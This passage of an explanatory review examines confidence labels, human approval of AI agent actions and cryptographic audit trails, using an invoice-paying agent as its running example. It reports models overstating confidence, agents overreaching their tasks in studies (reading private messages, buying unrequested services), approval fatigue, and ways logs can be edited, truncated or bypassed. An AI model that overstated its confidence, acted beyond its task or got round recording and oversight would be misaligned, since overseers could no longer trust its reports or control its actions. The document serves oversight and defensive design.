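The mathematical argument for using the lowest score is weaker. It starts from five conditions that any combining rule should meet, including that the result never exceeds the lowest score. Multiplying the scores also meets all five, so to single out the minimum it needs a further requirement that counting the same evidence twice must not change the result. This makes sense for copies of one document, but the three claims about the invoice are different, and each adds its own chance of error.

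Gilda and Gilda accept that the minimum is too cautious for independent evidence, where a second source should raise confidence. They still use it everywhere for now, because they prefer too little confidence to too much. They suggest multiplication as a future alternative for independent evidence. But multiplying the scores of two sources at 0.60 would give 0.36, which is less than either source alone. To raise confidence, one must multiply the chances of error instead, as in the contract example.

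The rule also gives teams an incentive to leave weak evidence out of the record. In one of the paper's examples, a formal proof (1.0), a systematic test (0.95) and a blog post (0.70) all support the same decision, which therefore scores 0.70. The recommended fix is to replace the blog post with an experiment. But a team could raise the score to 0.95 just by deleting the post, and an auditor would then see a higher score based on a less complete record.

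Gilda and Gilda's evidence concerns expiry dates. They looked back at 62 design decisions in two of their own projects, one with a single developer and the other with two. Within two months, 14 decisions (23 per cent) had expired evidence. The teams discovered 12 of these during incidents or while reworking code, and the other two were found only in the audit.

Gilda and Gilda assigned the validity periods themselves, 60 days in one project and 45 in the other, and shorter periods automatically produce more expired evidence. They acknowledge this and add that they don't know when any decision stopped being right. The audit makes it plausible that teams lose track of old assumptions, but it did not test the layers, the ceilings or the weakest-link rule.

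### Six words in a fixed order

A reviewer may find a word easier to use than a score. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) proposes an open specification for the record that accompanies an AI system's output, including rules that turn several scores into one of six labels. The evidence, coherence and freshness scores roughly cover how well sources ground the output, whether they agree and whether they are current. Software tries the rules from top to bottom and stops at the first that applies.

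| Order | Label | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speculative | Evidence below 0.05 |
| 2 | Contested | Coherence below 0.40 and evidence at least 0.20 |
| 3 | Outdated | Freshness below 0.30 |
| 4 | Stable | Grounded confidence at least 0.65, evidence at least 0.60, coherence at least 0.72 and a further score, attributed mass, at least 0.65 |
| 5 | Probable | Evidence at least 0.35 and declared confidence at least 0.45, or grounded confidence at least 0.55 |
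| 6 | Uncertain | None of the above |

A claim with evidence and coherence of 0.90, grounded confidence and attributed mass of 0.80, and freshness of 0.25 meets every condition for "stable", but it is labeled "outdated" because that rule applies first. A claim with evidence of only 0.10 and the same freshness also becomes "outdated". The reader can't tell from the label whether a claim is strong and needs a quick update or never had much evidence.

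Declared confidence is the model's own figure, while the system computes grounded confidence from recorded components. Suppose a claim has evidence of 0.35, grounded confidence of 0.40, and acceptable coherence and freshness. The label is "uncertain" if the model declares 0.40 but "probable" if it declares 0.45, even though the evidence is the same. Models that overstate their confidence as much as the ones Kaddour and colleagues tested could easily declare 0.45.

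KLM does record a warning sign for such cases, the confidence gap:

gap = declared confidence − grounded confidence.

A model that declares 0.95 when its grounded confidence is 0.20 has a gap of 0.75, but none of the six rules uses the gap. With evidence of 0.35, this claim would still be labelled "probable" unless the sources conflicted or were out of date. An accounts department that relied on KLM would need to check the gap as well as the label.

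### Missing measurements

If the software can't measure something, KLM requires it to record the value as missing and give a machine-readable reason. It must not enter zero or a default value, because a zero for freshness would label a claim "outdated" when nobody knows how old its sources are. The gap between the two confidence figures is likewise available only when both exist.

The label rules skip any condition that needs a missing value. This avoids falsely labeling claims "outdated", but if freshness is missing and the other scores are high, the claim is labeled "stable", because the rule for that label does not use freshness. A supplier entry of unknown age then gets the same label as one that somebody checked yesterday. A careful auditor can find the missing value in the full record, but not from the label alone.

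Ozturk and Aydiner's own system did not always follow the rule. They found four missing values without reasons in a production record from August 2026, and a demonstration record from September had nine.

### What the tests of KLM found

Ozturk and Aydiner have a stake in the results. Ozturk founded Nage AI, which maintains KLM and develops its reference implementation, and Aydiner advises the company. They disclose this and report their failures in unusual detail.

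They have not yet run their planned human evaluation, in which people would judge whether the attached evidence fully supports, partly supports or does not support each claim. They also have not tested whether the labels match what independent assessors would conclude.

They did test an automatic score based on the words a claim shares with its source, using 12 claims that the source didn't address and 64 that it contradicted. The unaddressed claims should have scored higher, with a required AUROC of at least 0.65. The result was 0.008, so the ranking was almost completely reversed, with an unaddressed claim scoring higher than a contradicted one in fewer than 1% of pairs.

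The likely reason is that a claim with one wrong digit in an account number contradicts its source but shares nearly all of its words, while a claim shares few words with a source about something else. Contradicted claims even had a higher average score than supported ones, 0.89 compared with 0.78.

A separate detector, which compares numbers, dates, names and negations, caught 52 of 59 contradicted claims in a constructed test. It did much worse on answers from a live system, where its main version flagged 33 of 59 invented answers but also 46 of 137 sound ones. According to Ozturk's October 2026 review of the system, the word-overlap score does not affect the label or grounded confidence, and the detector is not connected to the live scores. The failures therefore don't show that the six labels are wrong, but they leave the labels without a tested way to recognise that a source contradicts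 a claim.

### Where a threshold could come from

Ozturk and Aydiner give no derivation for their thresholds, such as 0.72 for coherence, and Gilda and Gilda give none for their ceilings. A small change near a cutoff can change the label, as when freshness falls from 0.30 to 0.29, while a large change elsewhere may have no effect.

A company could justify a threshold by collecting claims labelled "stable", checking them later and publishing the share that turned out to be right. "Stable" has no stated range of probabilities, as the climate panel's "likely" does, so one reader may reasonably take it to mean 70 per cent and another 99 per cent.

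Another way is to start from the cost of a mistake. Suppose a check by a clerk costs 20 euros and always catches a wrong payment, and that a wrong payment loses the whole amount. Paying without a check makes sense only if the probability *p* that the payment is right satisfies

*p* > 1 − 20 / amount.

The threshold is about 99.6 per cent for a payment of 4,800 euros and 60 per cent for one of 50 euros. A single threshold can't suit both, so a company would have to set one for each kind of decision, and would need calibrated probabilities to apply them.

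King and colleagues tested their labels in a similar way, by averaging the benefit of accepting or declining an agent's work over many levels of risk. Declining everything scores zero. Asking Qwen directly for its confidence scored −0.57 on EnterpriseOps-Gym, so a user who relied on that confidence would have done better to decline all the work. Multiplying the labels for the separate claims scored 0.08, only slightly better than declining everything.

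Even with a well-chosen threshold, a combined label gives the reader less information than the claims behind it. In another of King and colleagues' runs, an agent entered a forbidden value, the system rejected it, and the agent corrected it. The graph included the mistake but omitted the correction, so the policy claim scored 0.10 and the successful run scored 0.08 overall. A user who saw only "8 per cent" would probably reject the work. A user who also saw the claims and steps could trace the low score to the rejected value, find the correction and overrule the label.

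## How labels change what systems and reviewers do

A label on the payment matters only if it changes what happens to the invoice. Software can use the label to decide whether to pay the invoice, hold it or send it to a clerk, and the clerk can use the label to decide how closely to check the invoice.

### How overconfidence defeats a threshold

The previous section's threshold comes from comparing two costs. Suppose a clerk's check costs 20 euros and catches every error, while a wrong payment loses the full 4,800 euros. If the payment is right with probability *p*, paying unchecked is cheaper only if

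(1 − *p*) × 4,800 < 20, which means *p* > 1 − 20/4,800 ≈ 0.9958.

The company can therefore tolerate at most one wrong payment in 240.

Suppose the agent gives each of 100 such payments a 99.7 per cent chance of being right, so the software pays them all. If the label is calibrated, the expected loss is 1,440 euros, which is 560 euros less than the 2,000 euros that checks would cost. If only 97 of the payments are right, the company loses 14,400 euros. The label is then off by 2.7 percentage points, which would count as good calibration in most of the experiments described earlier.

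Wrong payments are so rare that even 1,000 past results may not reveal a label that is slightly too high. About four of every 1,000 payments go wrong at a success rate of 99.58 per cent, and about seven at 99.3 per cent. A convincing forgery also raises the agent's confidence in the invoice that most needs a check.

### Choosing among seven actions

An agent can do more than pay or check. *MARC* (c4tz, 2026) lists seven options: answer, ask for clarification, retrieve evidence, use another tool, deliberate further, abstain, or escalate to a human or a higher authority. MARC is an Internet-Draft, a working document in the format of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is one contributor's proposal, not a standard, and this version expired in November 2026.

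Under MARC, software with low confidence must identify the main source of the uncertainty and what could reduce it before choosing an action.

| Main source of uncertainty | Preferred action | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Ask for clarification | "Pay the March invoice" fits two invoices |
| Missing evidence | Retrieve | Only the e-mail gives the account number, so the agent looks for a contract |
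| Conflicting evidence | Retrieve, use a tool or escalate | The contract and the e-mail give different numbers |
| Limited capability | Use a tool if one would help, otherwise abstain or escalate | The agent can't read a scanned page |
| Safety, law or policy | Follow the governing policy | Company rules require approval for a new account |

The agent might be 60 per cent confident in all five cases, but sending them all to a clerk would waste time on those a look-up could settle. The software reassesses a case after retrieving evidence, using a tool or deliberating, and the operator has to limit how often it can do so.

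MARC also requires the record to show what a confidence label refers to. If the agent asks the clerk which invoice to pay, "high" could mean that asking is the right action, but a clerk who sees only "high" might think the invoice is safe.

MARC suits answers better than payments. It treats a tool call as a way to reduce uncertainty before the next assessment, but a payment is also a tool call, and a later assessment can't undo it. The draft requires a confidence figure for an answer but lets software omit it for a tool call. A company could therefore follow MARC without recording how likely a payment was to be correct, unless it treated "this invoice should be paid" as an answer. c4tz also notes that following the format does not show that a system is accurate or calibrated.

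### Asserted, denied or undetermined

A system that compares a probability with a threshold always reaches a verdict, even when the evidence is inconclusive. In *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, Jülich (2026) proposes a stricter rule for AI systems that make public claims in high-stakes matters, such as whether a politician is corrupt. The system may assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate, meaning grounds that an auditor can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it must return "undetermined". Jülich calls this the Brouwerian assertibility constraint, after the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that people may assert a mathematical statement only if they have a construction that proves it.

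For a quantity with a threshold *τ*, suppose the evidence guarantees that the true value lies between *ℓ* and *u*. The system then returns

- asserted, if *ℓ* ≥ *τ*
- denied, if *u* < *τ*
- undetermined in every other case.

In Jülich's example, a gift to a cabinet secretary counts as material if it is worth at least 500,000 dollars. The first records place its value between 300,000 and 800,000 dollars, so the part of the claim about materiality is undetermined. New documents narrow the range to between 760,000 and 840,000 dollars, which is entirely above the threshold, so the gift counts as material.

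In the invoice case, the e-mail neither establishes nor refutes that the account belongs to the supplier, so the status is undetermined, with a code for missing evidence. A bank's confirmation that someone else owns the account could support a denial, but a failure to confirm that the supplier owns it could not.

Jülich proves that a system which gives a certified yes or no in every case must contain a procedure that decides every case. Where no such procedure exists, designers must issue some verdicts without certificates, treat missing proof as denial, exclude the hard cases, or accept a third status, "undetermined". This status therefore differs from an ordinary option to abstain, which an operator can tune to get fewer errors or more answers. An operator can still make a system look more decisive by excluding difficult questions, so a low share of undetermined cases means little unless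 the reader knows which questions were excluded.

The interval test could make the payment threshold safer. If the company's test results support only a range of 99.0 to 99.9 per cent, which includes the 99.58 threshold, the software should flag the invoice for a check even though the agent's own estimate is 99.7. Jülich would usually want more than this, because a success rate over past cases does not show the grounds for a particular claim. That demand makes sense for a public accusation but seems excessive for a company risking its own money on small invoices. The label "undetermined" also doesn't settle what the company should do, since holding the invoice is itself a decision, and it makes an honest supplier wait for payment.

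### A correct claim and an unauthorised action

Even a certified claim may not entitle the agent to act. *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization* (Sabbaghziarani, Baker and colleagues, 2026) studied this with agents that merge medical data. The "label" in the title is the meaning an agent assigns to a file or column, not an epistemic label.

The data came from two brain-imaging collections covering people with schizophrenia and healthy controls. The "Dx" column codes diagnosis as 0 or 1, but there is no documentation of which value means schizophrenia. Even if an agent guesses correctly, it lacks the evidence to justify writing its guess into the merged data.

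Two small models, Gemma4-12B and Qwen3-4B, each worked through 230 cases twice, once without seeing the earlier proposal they were supposed to check and once with it in view. In each case, the model had to name the meaning and choose whether to accept, repair, abstain or escalate. The model's own proposal counted as unsafe if it would commit a change that the evidence did not justify.

| Model and condition | Meaning agrees with reference | Action agrees with reference | Unsafe |
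|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4, proposal hidden | 85.7% | 40.9% | 37.8% |
| Gemma4, proposal shown | 87.0% | 83.0% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3, proposal hidden | 60.0% | 26.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3, proposal shown | 72.6% | 37.4% | 35.2% |

When Gemma4 could see the proposal, it chose the right action twice as often, but its agreement on meaning barely changed. Qwen3 got more meanings right but became less safe, partly because it committed itself more often. Some of Gemma4's gain may come from the design, since an agent can object to a proposal only if it can see it. The reference answers came from the researchers' own rules, so the percentages measure consistency with those rules, not truth.

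Two further tests found problems that the usual scores would miss. When the researchers required a field stating whether the agent agreed with the proposal, every output was valid machine-readable text, but 10 per cent of Gemma4's outputs and 33 per cent of Qwen3's lacked the field. The researchers also wrote a program that always repeated its first answer. It got every original case right and failed every pair in which they had changed the decisive evidence. They did not run the language models on those pairs, so the test shows only that ordinary accuracy can't detect an agent that ignores new evidence.

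A separate program blocked unsafe proposals before they reached the data. In one collection, this made all 157 rows unusable because the program held back Gemma4's reading of the diagnosis column, even though that reading matched the working diagnosis in every row. An accounts department would face the same trade-off if its rules required approval for a new account. Paying without approval would break the rules even if the account number were correct, and enforcing them would sometimes delay a legitimate payment.

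### What people do with confidence labels and citations

When software escalates an invoice, a clerk has to judge it. The best recent experiments on how labels affect such judgements tested members of the public using chatbot and search answers.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American users of AI a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medication. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, sources combined with confident or doubtful wording, or no indicator. High confidence raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Correct answers scored 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so the label affected ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did, and its effect was similar for right and wrong answers. Once participants learned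 whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference to their trust.

The researchers varied confidence independently of correctness, so the labels contained no useful information. The experiment shows that people follow a label without knowing whether it is reliable. It does not show that a calibrated label would fail to help them.

Citations can have the same effect. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), a representative sample of 4,927 American adults rated search answers on public issues such as inflation and vaccines. Reference links raised trust, and invalid or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. Highlighting uncertain passages in colour lowered trust, even when passages the model was confident about were highlighted too. Participants also spent less time evaluating answers with this highlighting. The study measured trust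 and willingness to share, not whether people could tell true answers from false ones.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) measured accuracy in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an AI answer, and four of those answers were correct. Participants could follow links or search the web. One group saw no information about the AI's uncertainty, and the others saw it for the whole answer, each reasoning step or each word.

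| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 55.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | No significant change | 61.7% |
| Each step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | No significant change | 64.8% |

Word-level labels made people agree with the AI more often, while step-level labels made them check less and reduced web searches from 34.2 to 24.7 per cent. No label improved accuracy, but the differences were not statistically significant, so the labels didn't clearly make answers worse. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that the AI's own estimates were often overconfident, and each level used a different method and display, so the amount of detail may not explain all the differences.

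Some wording seems to help. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than a less personal phrase did. This supports the point in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) that calibration alone is often not enough to assess the risk of overreliance, and researchers also need to measure what people do.

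### What readers think the label means

In interviews with eight AI users, Warren and colleagues found that "confidence" meant different things to different people. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or came from the source. One participant thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, and a clerk who reads "95 per cent" that way would see no reason to check it again.

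Language models and people can read the same probability word differently. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models to turn 11 probability expressions into numbers and compared the results with a summary of 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, but they gave "possible" an average of about 51 per cent. The human average was about 37 per cent, with people split between readings near zero and near 50.

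Models also gave higher numbers than people for both "likely" and "unlikely", which could mislead a clerk in opposite directions. A clerk who reads that an invoice is "unlikely to be forged" may infer a lower risk of forgery than the model's number implies, while "likely genuine" may lead the clerk to infer a higher one. The models rated the words in isolation, so their use in a real report may differ, but a fixed numerical range for each word, like the climate panel's, would reduce the risk of misreading.

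### Approval fatigue

Reviewers who receive too many requests may stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code, a programming agent, used to require approval before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of its permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of its plans. The high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most commands are probably safe.

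In a controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use an AI agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic used these figures to justify making the automated check the default. The testers may have been less careful in an artificial project than they would be with their own files.

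In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents' problems with files and found automatic approval in 80 and uninformative prompts in 31. For example, a prompt may show a short, routine-looking command that runs a script whose contents the user can't see.

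Asking less often is not enough by itself. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through 18 simulated actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who were asked about every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these. Another group first wrote rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower.

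The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for the other group, but approved 67 per cent of the prompts for excessive actions, compared with the other group's 40 per cent. Prompt fatigue can't easily explain the higher approval rate. Perhaps writing rules made people feel protected, or perhaps they wanted some of the extra actions. All 31 people who saw a prompt for an unrequested call to the airport approved it. Yan also added some participants to the rule-writing group without random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start.

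These results undermine the threshold rule's assumption that a clerk catches every error. If a check catches only a share *d* of wrong payments, paying unchecked is cheaper when

*d* × (1 − *p*) × 4,800 < 20.

With *d* = 0.136, the catch rate in Anthropic's test, the threshold falls from 99.58 to about 96.9 per cent. The catch rate for invoices may differ, since the test used shell commands and a 20-euro check should involve more than a click. But the calculation shows why a company can't make payments safer just by sending more of them to the same clerk. Each extra request may reduce *d* for all the others, while the payments the clerk approves will still be recorded as "approved by a human".

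### Who should see the labels

One reason to show labels is that people want them. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, 79 per cent said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice. A label can also direct attention to a weak claim, and if it includes the grounds and not just a score such as "58 per cent", readers can challenge them. For example, if the accounts department tells a supplier that nobody has confirmed the new account number, the supplier can offer proof.

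The argument for reserving labels for machines and auditors is that software can apply a tested threshold consistently, while people may follow a bad label or check less because one is there. c4tz advises against showing users percentages unless someone has calibrated them for that kind of task and tested their effect on reliance. Warren and colleagues suggest cautious confidence labels, since people punish a confident mistake more than an unnecessary warning. In a payment system, however, deliberately low figures would be a mistake, because they would send more invoices to the clerk and distort the threshold calculation.

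The evidence favours giving different readers different parts of the record. Software would use the probability, auditors would have access to the whole record, and the clerk would see the doubtful claim, its source and the next step: "Only the e-mail gives this account number. Call the supplier on the number already on file." This is close to c4tz's advice to show confidence with what it refers to, the source of the uncertainty and a recommended action. But none of these experiments tested such a message on people who approve payments. A company could test one by mixing known forgeries into its clerks' work and counting how many they catch with and without the message.

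## How a cryptographic audit trail works and what it proves

A note that a clerk approved a payment, or that an account number came only from an e-mail, helps an investigator only if nobody has changed it since. After a fraud, an employee might edit the record to show that the account number came from the company database. A cryptographic audit trail can expose that edit, though it can't prevent it.

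Most parts of a cryptographic audit trail are decades old. In 1991, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking the timestamps of documents through hashes, so that nobody could backdate one document without disturbing the others. In the late 1990s, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey worked out how to protect log entries made before an attacker takes over the computer. In 2009, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed how a tree of hashes makes such logs quick to check. Certificate Transparency, which dates from 2013, uses such trees in public logs of the certificates that identify websites.

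### Three records in a chain

Suppose the purchasing agent's software writes three records while it handles the invoice. Before hashing each record, the software has to convert it into a fixed sequence of bytes. Otherwise two programs might write the same record with its fields in a different order and get different hashes, even though the content was unchanged. AIREP, Abak's experimental protocol, uses a standard form of JSON, a common text format for structured data. It also rejects any record that repeats a field name, because if a record listed two amounts, 4,800 and 48,000, one program might read the first and another the second.

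An earlier version of AIREP's rules was ambiguous about exactly which bytes to sign. When an outside programmer wrote software for that version, AIREP's own checking programs rejected some plausible readings of the rules. The current version specifies every byte.

The software then hashes each record together with the hash of the one before it. If *r*ᵢ is record number *i* in its fixed form, its hash is

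*h*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁),

where ‖ joins two strings of bytes and *H* is a hash function. AIREP uses SHA-256, whose hashes are 32 bytes long. The first record has no predecessor and uses a row of zeros instead. The hashes below are invented and only four characters long.

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The database lists the supplier as approved | 0000 | 9f2c |
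| 2 | The account number comes from the e-mail | 9f2c | 41d7 |
| 3 | The agent orders a payment of 4,800 euros | 41d7 | c08e |

Now the employee opens record 2 and replaces "the e-mail" with "the company database". The edited record hashes to, say, b65a. Record 3 still contains 41d7, so anyone who recomputes the chain finds a mismatch.

But an employee can also write b65a into record 3 and recompute that record's hash, which makes the chain consistent again. A computer can do this for a million records in seconds. A hash chain alone therefore protects only against people who can't rewrite every later record, or who face an auditor with an independent copy of a later hash.

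### Signatures and witnesses

A digital signature makes the rewriting harder. The software signs each record's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An employee without the private key can recompute the hashes of records 2 and 3 but can't sign them.

An AIREP record names the signature method it uses, but the checking program must not rely on that name. The hash doesn't cover the name, so anyone could change it. The program instead takes the method and the public key from the auditor's own settings.

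Signatures don't stop the company itself from rewriting its whole history, because it holds the private key and could re-sign every record. To guard against this, the trail needs a witness, an independent party that signs the trail's latest state. In AIREP, the witness signs the chain's identity, the number and hash of its latest record, its length and the time, and doesn't need to see the invoice. If a witness has signed "three records, ending in c08e", the company can't later present three different records as the original ones.

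The company can still rewrite records made after the witness's last signature. If the witness signs hourly, the company has up to an hour to alter a record.

### Finding one record among a million

Suppose the trail has a million records and a supplier disputes one of them. With a chain, the company would have to hand over every later record so that the supplier could recompute the hashes up to the state the witness signed. That would be slow and would reveal other suppliers' payments.

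A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, avoids this. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single hash is left. This is the root, and the witness signs it. With four records whose hashes are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the root is

*H*(*H*(*a* ‖ *b*) ‖ *H*(*c* ‖ *d*)).

To prove that the second record belongs to the tree, the company gives the supplier that record and the hashes *a* and *H*(*c* ‖ *d*). The supplier hashes the record to get *b*, hashes *a* and *b* together, hashes the result with *H*(*c* ‖ *d*), and compares the outcome with the signed root. A forged record would produce a different root unless someone could find two inputs with the same hash, which a sound hash function makes infeasible.

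Each level of the tree adds one hash to the proof and doubles the number of records it can cover. A million records need

log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9,

so 20 levels. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes 640 bytes, and two million records would need only 32 bytes more.

The same tree can also show that a newer state extends an older one without rewriting any of it. IETF's *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* covers both kinds of proof, which it calls "inclusion" and "consistency", and defines a signed receipt to carry them.

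### Seven attacks

| Attack | Invoice example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a record | "E-mail" becomes "company database" in record 2 | The hash in record 3, or a signature or witnessed state if the edited record is the latest |
| Deleting a record from the middle | Record 2 disappears | The hash in record 3 and the gap in the numbering |
| Cutting off the end | Record 3, with the payment, disappears | A witnessed state that includes record 3 |
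| Rewriting the whole chain | All three records get new contents and hashes | Signatures if the attacker has no key, a witnessed state if the attacker has one |
| Showing different versions to different people | The auditor gets a chain with a manager's approval, the supplier one without | Comparing the signed states that each of them received |
| Never recording an event | The agent pays through a route that bypasses the recorder | Nothing in the trail, but perhaps the bank's records |
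| Recording a false event | The software writes "company database" from the start | Nothing in the trail, but perhaps the e-mail itself |

Cutting off the end of the audit trail is harder to detect than the table suggests. If the company hides both the payment record and the witness's latest statement, the remaining records are still consistent with each other. An auditor should therefore get the latest statement directly from the witness.

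A checking program can also wrongly report that records are missing from the end of a chain. In *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, Toraman (2026) forbids programs from reporting a missing end based on a statement whose signature they can't verify. Otherwise anyone could invent a statement about a fourth record and accuse an honest company of deleting it. A chain that has grown since the witness signed is not suspicious as long as the signed state appears at the right place in it.

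Toraman describes a further attack, in which someone with a different trusted key adds well-formed records to another agent's chain. Toraman requires each agent in a chain to use a single key, so verification would detect records added in the purchasing agent's name. It would not detect records added under a new agent's name, because the format has no list of who may write to a chain.

Two versions of a chain can both be internally consistent and correctly signed, so nobody can detect the deception by studying only one. A public log helps only if someone regularly checks that it shows everyone the same history. Toraman points out that a company that registers its records but leaves the log unmonitored has no defence against this attack.

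None of these mechanisms can detect events that were never recorded or were recorded falsely, because hashes, signatures and witnesses protect a record only after the software has written it. A false record passes the same checks as a true one. If the agent bypasses the recorder, the numbering shows no gap, because only recorded events get a number.

Even an honest company can produce a false record. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) describes an attacker who intercepts network traffic and sends back a forged confirmation. The software then records that the bank confirmed a payment that never went through.

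In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) suggest a partial remedy for unrecorded events. The program that all tool calls pass through could run on protected hardware that proves to outsiders which code it is running. An auditor could then check that nobody had switched off the recording. They have not built this, and they note that an attacker might still steal the hardware's key or find a way around the protected part.

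### What each level of AIREP establishes

Abak defines three classes of assurance, and each one adds a requirement to the one above it in the table.

| Class | Requirement | What it establishes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Valid structure and matching hashes | The record is internally consistent | Anyone can fabricate a whole new chain |
| Authenticated | A valid signature under a key the auditor accepts | The holder of that key signed the record | The key holder can rewrite the chain or cut off its end |
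| Witnessed | A recent signed statement from an independent witness | The chain is current and uncut up to the state the witness signed | A dishonest witness can sign conflicting states |

None of the classes proves that a record is true or that the company recorded everything. If a Witnessed record contains "approved by a human", an auditor knows that the entry carries the company's signature and belongs to the history the witness signed, but not whether the clerk read the invoice before approving it.

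A record can reach Authenticated only if the auditor accepted its public key beforehand, since a forger could put their own key in a record. A witness needs a different key and a different identity from the company's. The auditor must also have decided to treat the witness as independent, because one person can hold two keys. If the auditor doesn't know whether the company has revoked a key, the record stays at Core, and the checking program reports which check it could not perform.

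Outside evidence that AIREP works is limited. Joel Hillier, a programmer at another company, wrote an independent checking program for the current version, and it gave the expected result in 17 of 18 cases. Abak attributes the mismatch to an error in the expected results. As of September 2026, no outsider had written software that produces records in the current version, so nobody had shown that independently built producers and checkers work together.

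### A blockchain as the witness

A company and its supplier may not agree on a witness, especially once they are already in a dispute. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain for this, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. Their recorder intercepts each tool call, adds it to a hash chain, and builds a Merkle tree over every 100 events. It then links the tree's root *M*ₜ to the previous published value:

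*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁).

Only *R*ₜ and a pointer to its predecessor go onto the blockchain. The events stay with the company, which can encrypt each one with a separate key. In a dispute about three payments out of a thousand, the company can hand over three keys and keep the rest private. The rest stay private only while the master key for a group of events is secret, because it decrypts every event in the group.

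Bindschaedler and colleagues tested which layers catch which attacks by tampering with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions.

| Attack | Hash chain only | Merkle trees added | Blockchain added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Showing different versions | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed only the change to the final event, because no later event contains its hash. The 90 per cent figure reflects the choice of ten test positions, since only one of the 10,000 positions was vulnerable. The perfect scores for Merkle trees assume that the attacker does not alter the stored trees. An attacker with full control of the machine could rebuild them, and then only the values on the blockchain would reveal the change.

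Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Neither difference would matter to an agent that waits seconds for its model. The cost of publishing depends on the network and on how many events share a root. The figures below are for 100,000 events at one per second and combine measurements on a test network with assumed prices.

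| Events per root | Time open to rewriting | Main Ethereum network | Cheaper secondary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

A purchasing agent that handles a few invoices a day might take weeks to produce 100 events, and someone could rewrite any of them before then. Its company would do better to publish a root at fixed times, regardless of the number of events.

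The blockchain doesn't store the evidence, so if the company loses its records, the published value shows only that some log existed. The supplier also has to know which blockchain account belongs to the company. Otherwise, the company could publish a second history under another account. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test cheaper witnesses such as timestamping services, and they accept that these may be better when the parties have already agreed on an auditor. Such an agreement seems to us the more common situation for most companies' internal records.

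### Signed receipts for tool calls

*Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) gives the signing key to a separate service instead of the agent. A wrapper around each tool hashes the agent's request, forwards it, and hashes the tool's response. The service then signs a receipt containing both hashes, the tool's name and the time. For the invoice, the receipt would establish what the agent sent to the payment service and what came back, even if the agent later gave a different account. Smaller models and fixed rules check the receipts as they arrive and can trigger a pause of the agent.

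The receipts have two weaknesses. They contain no hash of the previous receipt, so deleting one leaves no broken link. Gupta likens the log to an uneditable diary but doesn't describe what would prevent such a deletion. The service also signs only after the tool has responded, so a crash between the payment and the signing could leave a completed payment without a receipt.

Gupta reports 150 test episodes, but the results are hard to use because the text and the table disagree.

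| Measure | Text | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in detection time compared with ordinary log monitoring | 12.4% | 45% (from 21.8 to 11.9 seconds) |
| False alarms | Under 7% | 9% |
| Time to stop the behaviour | About 6 seconds | 9.2 seconds |

Gupta also reports the share of episodes that could be perfectly reconstructed from signed receipts. It was 85 per cent for the full system and 62 per cent for a system with no verifier, which should not have had any signed receipts. The design may well be useful, but we can't tell from these numbers how useful it is.

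### Public logs and the agent-record drafts

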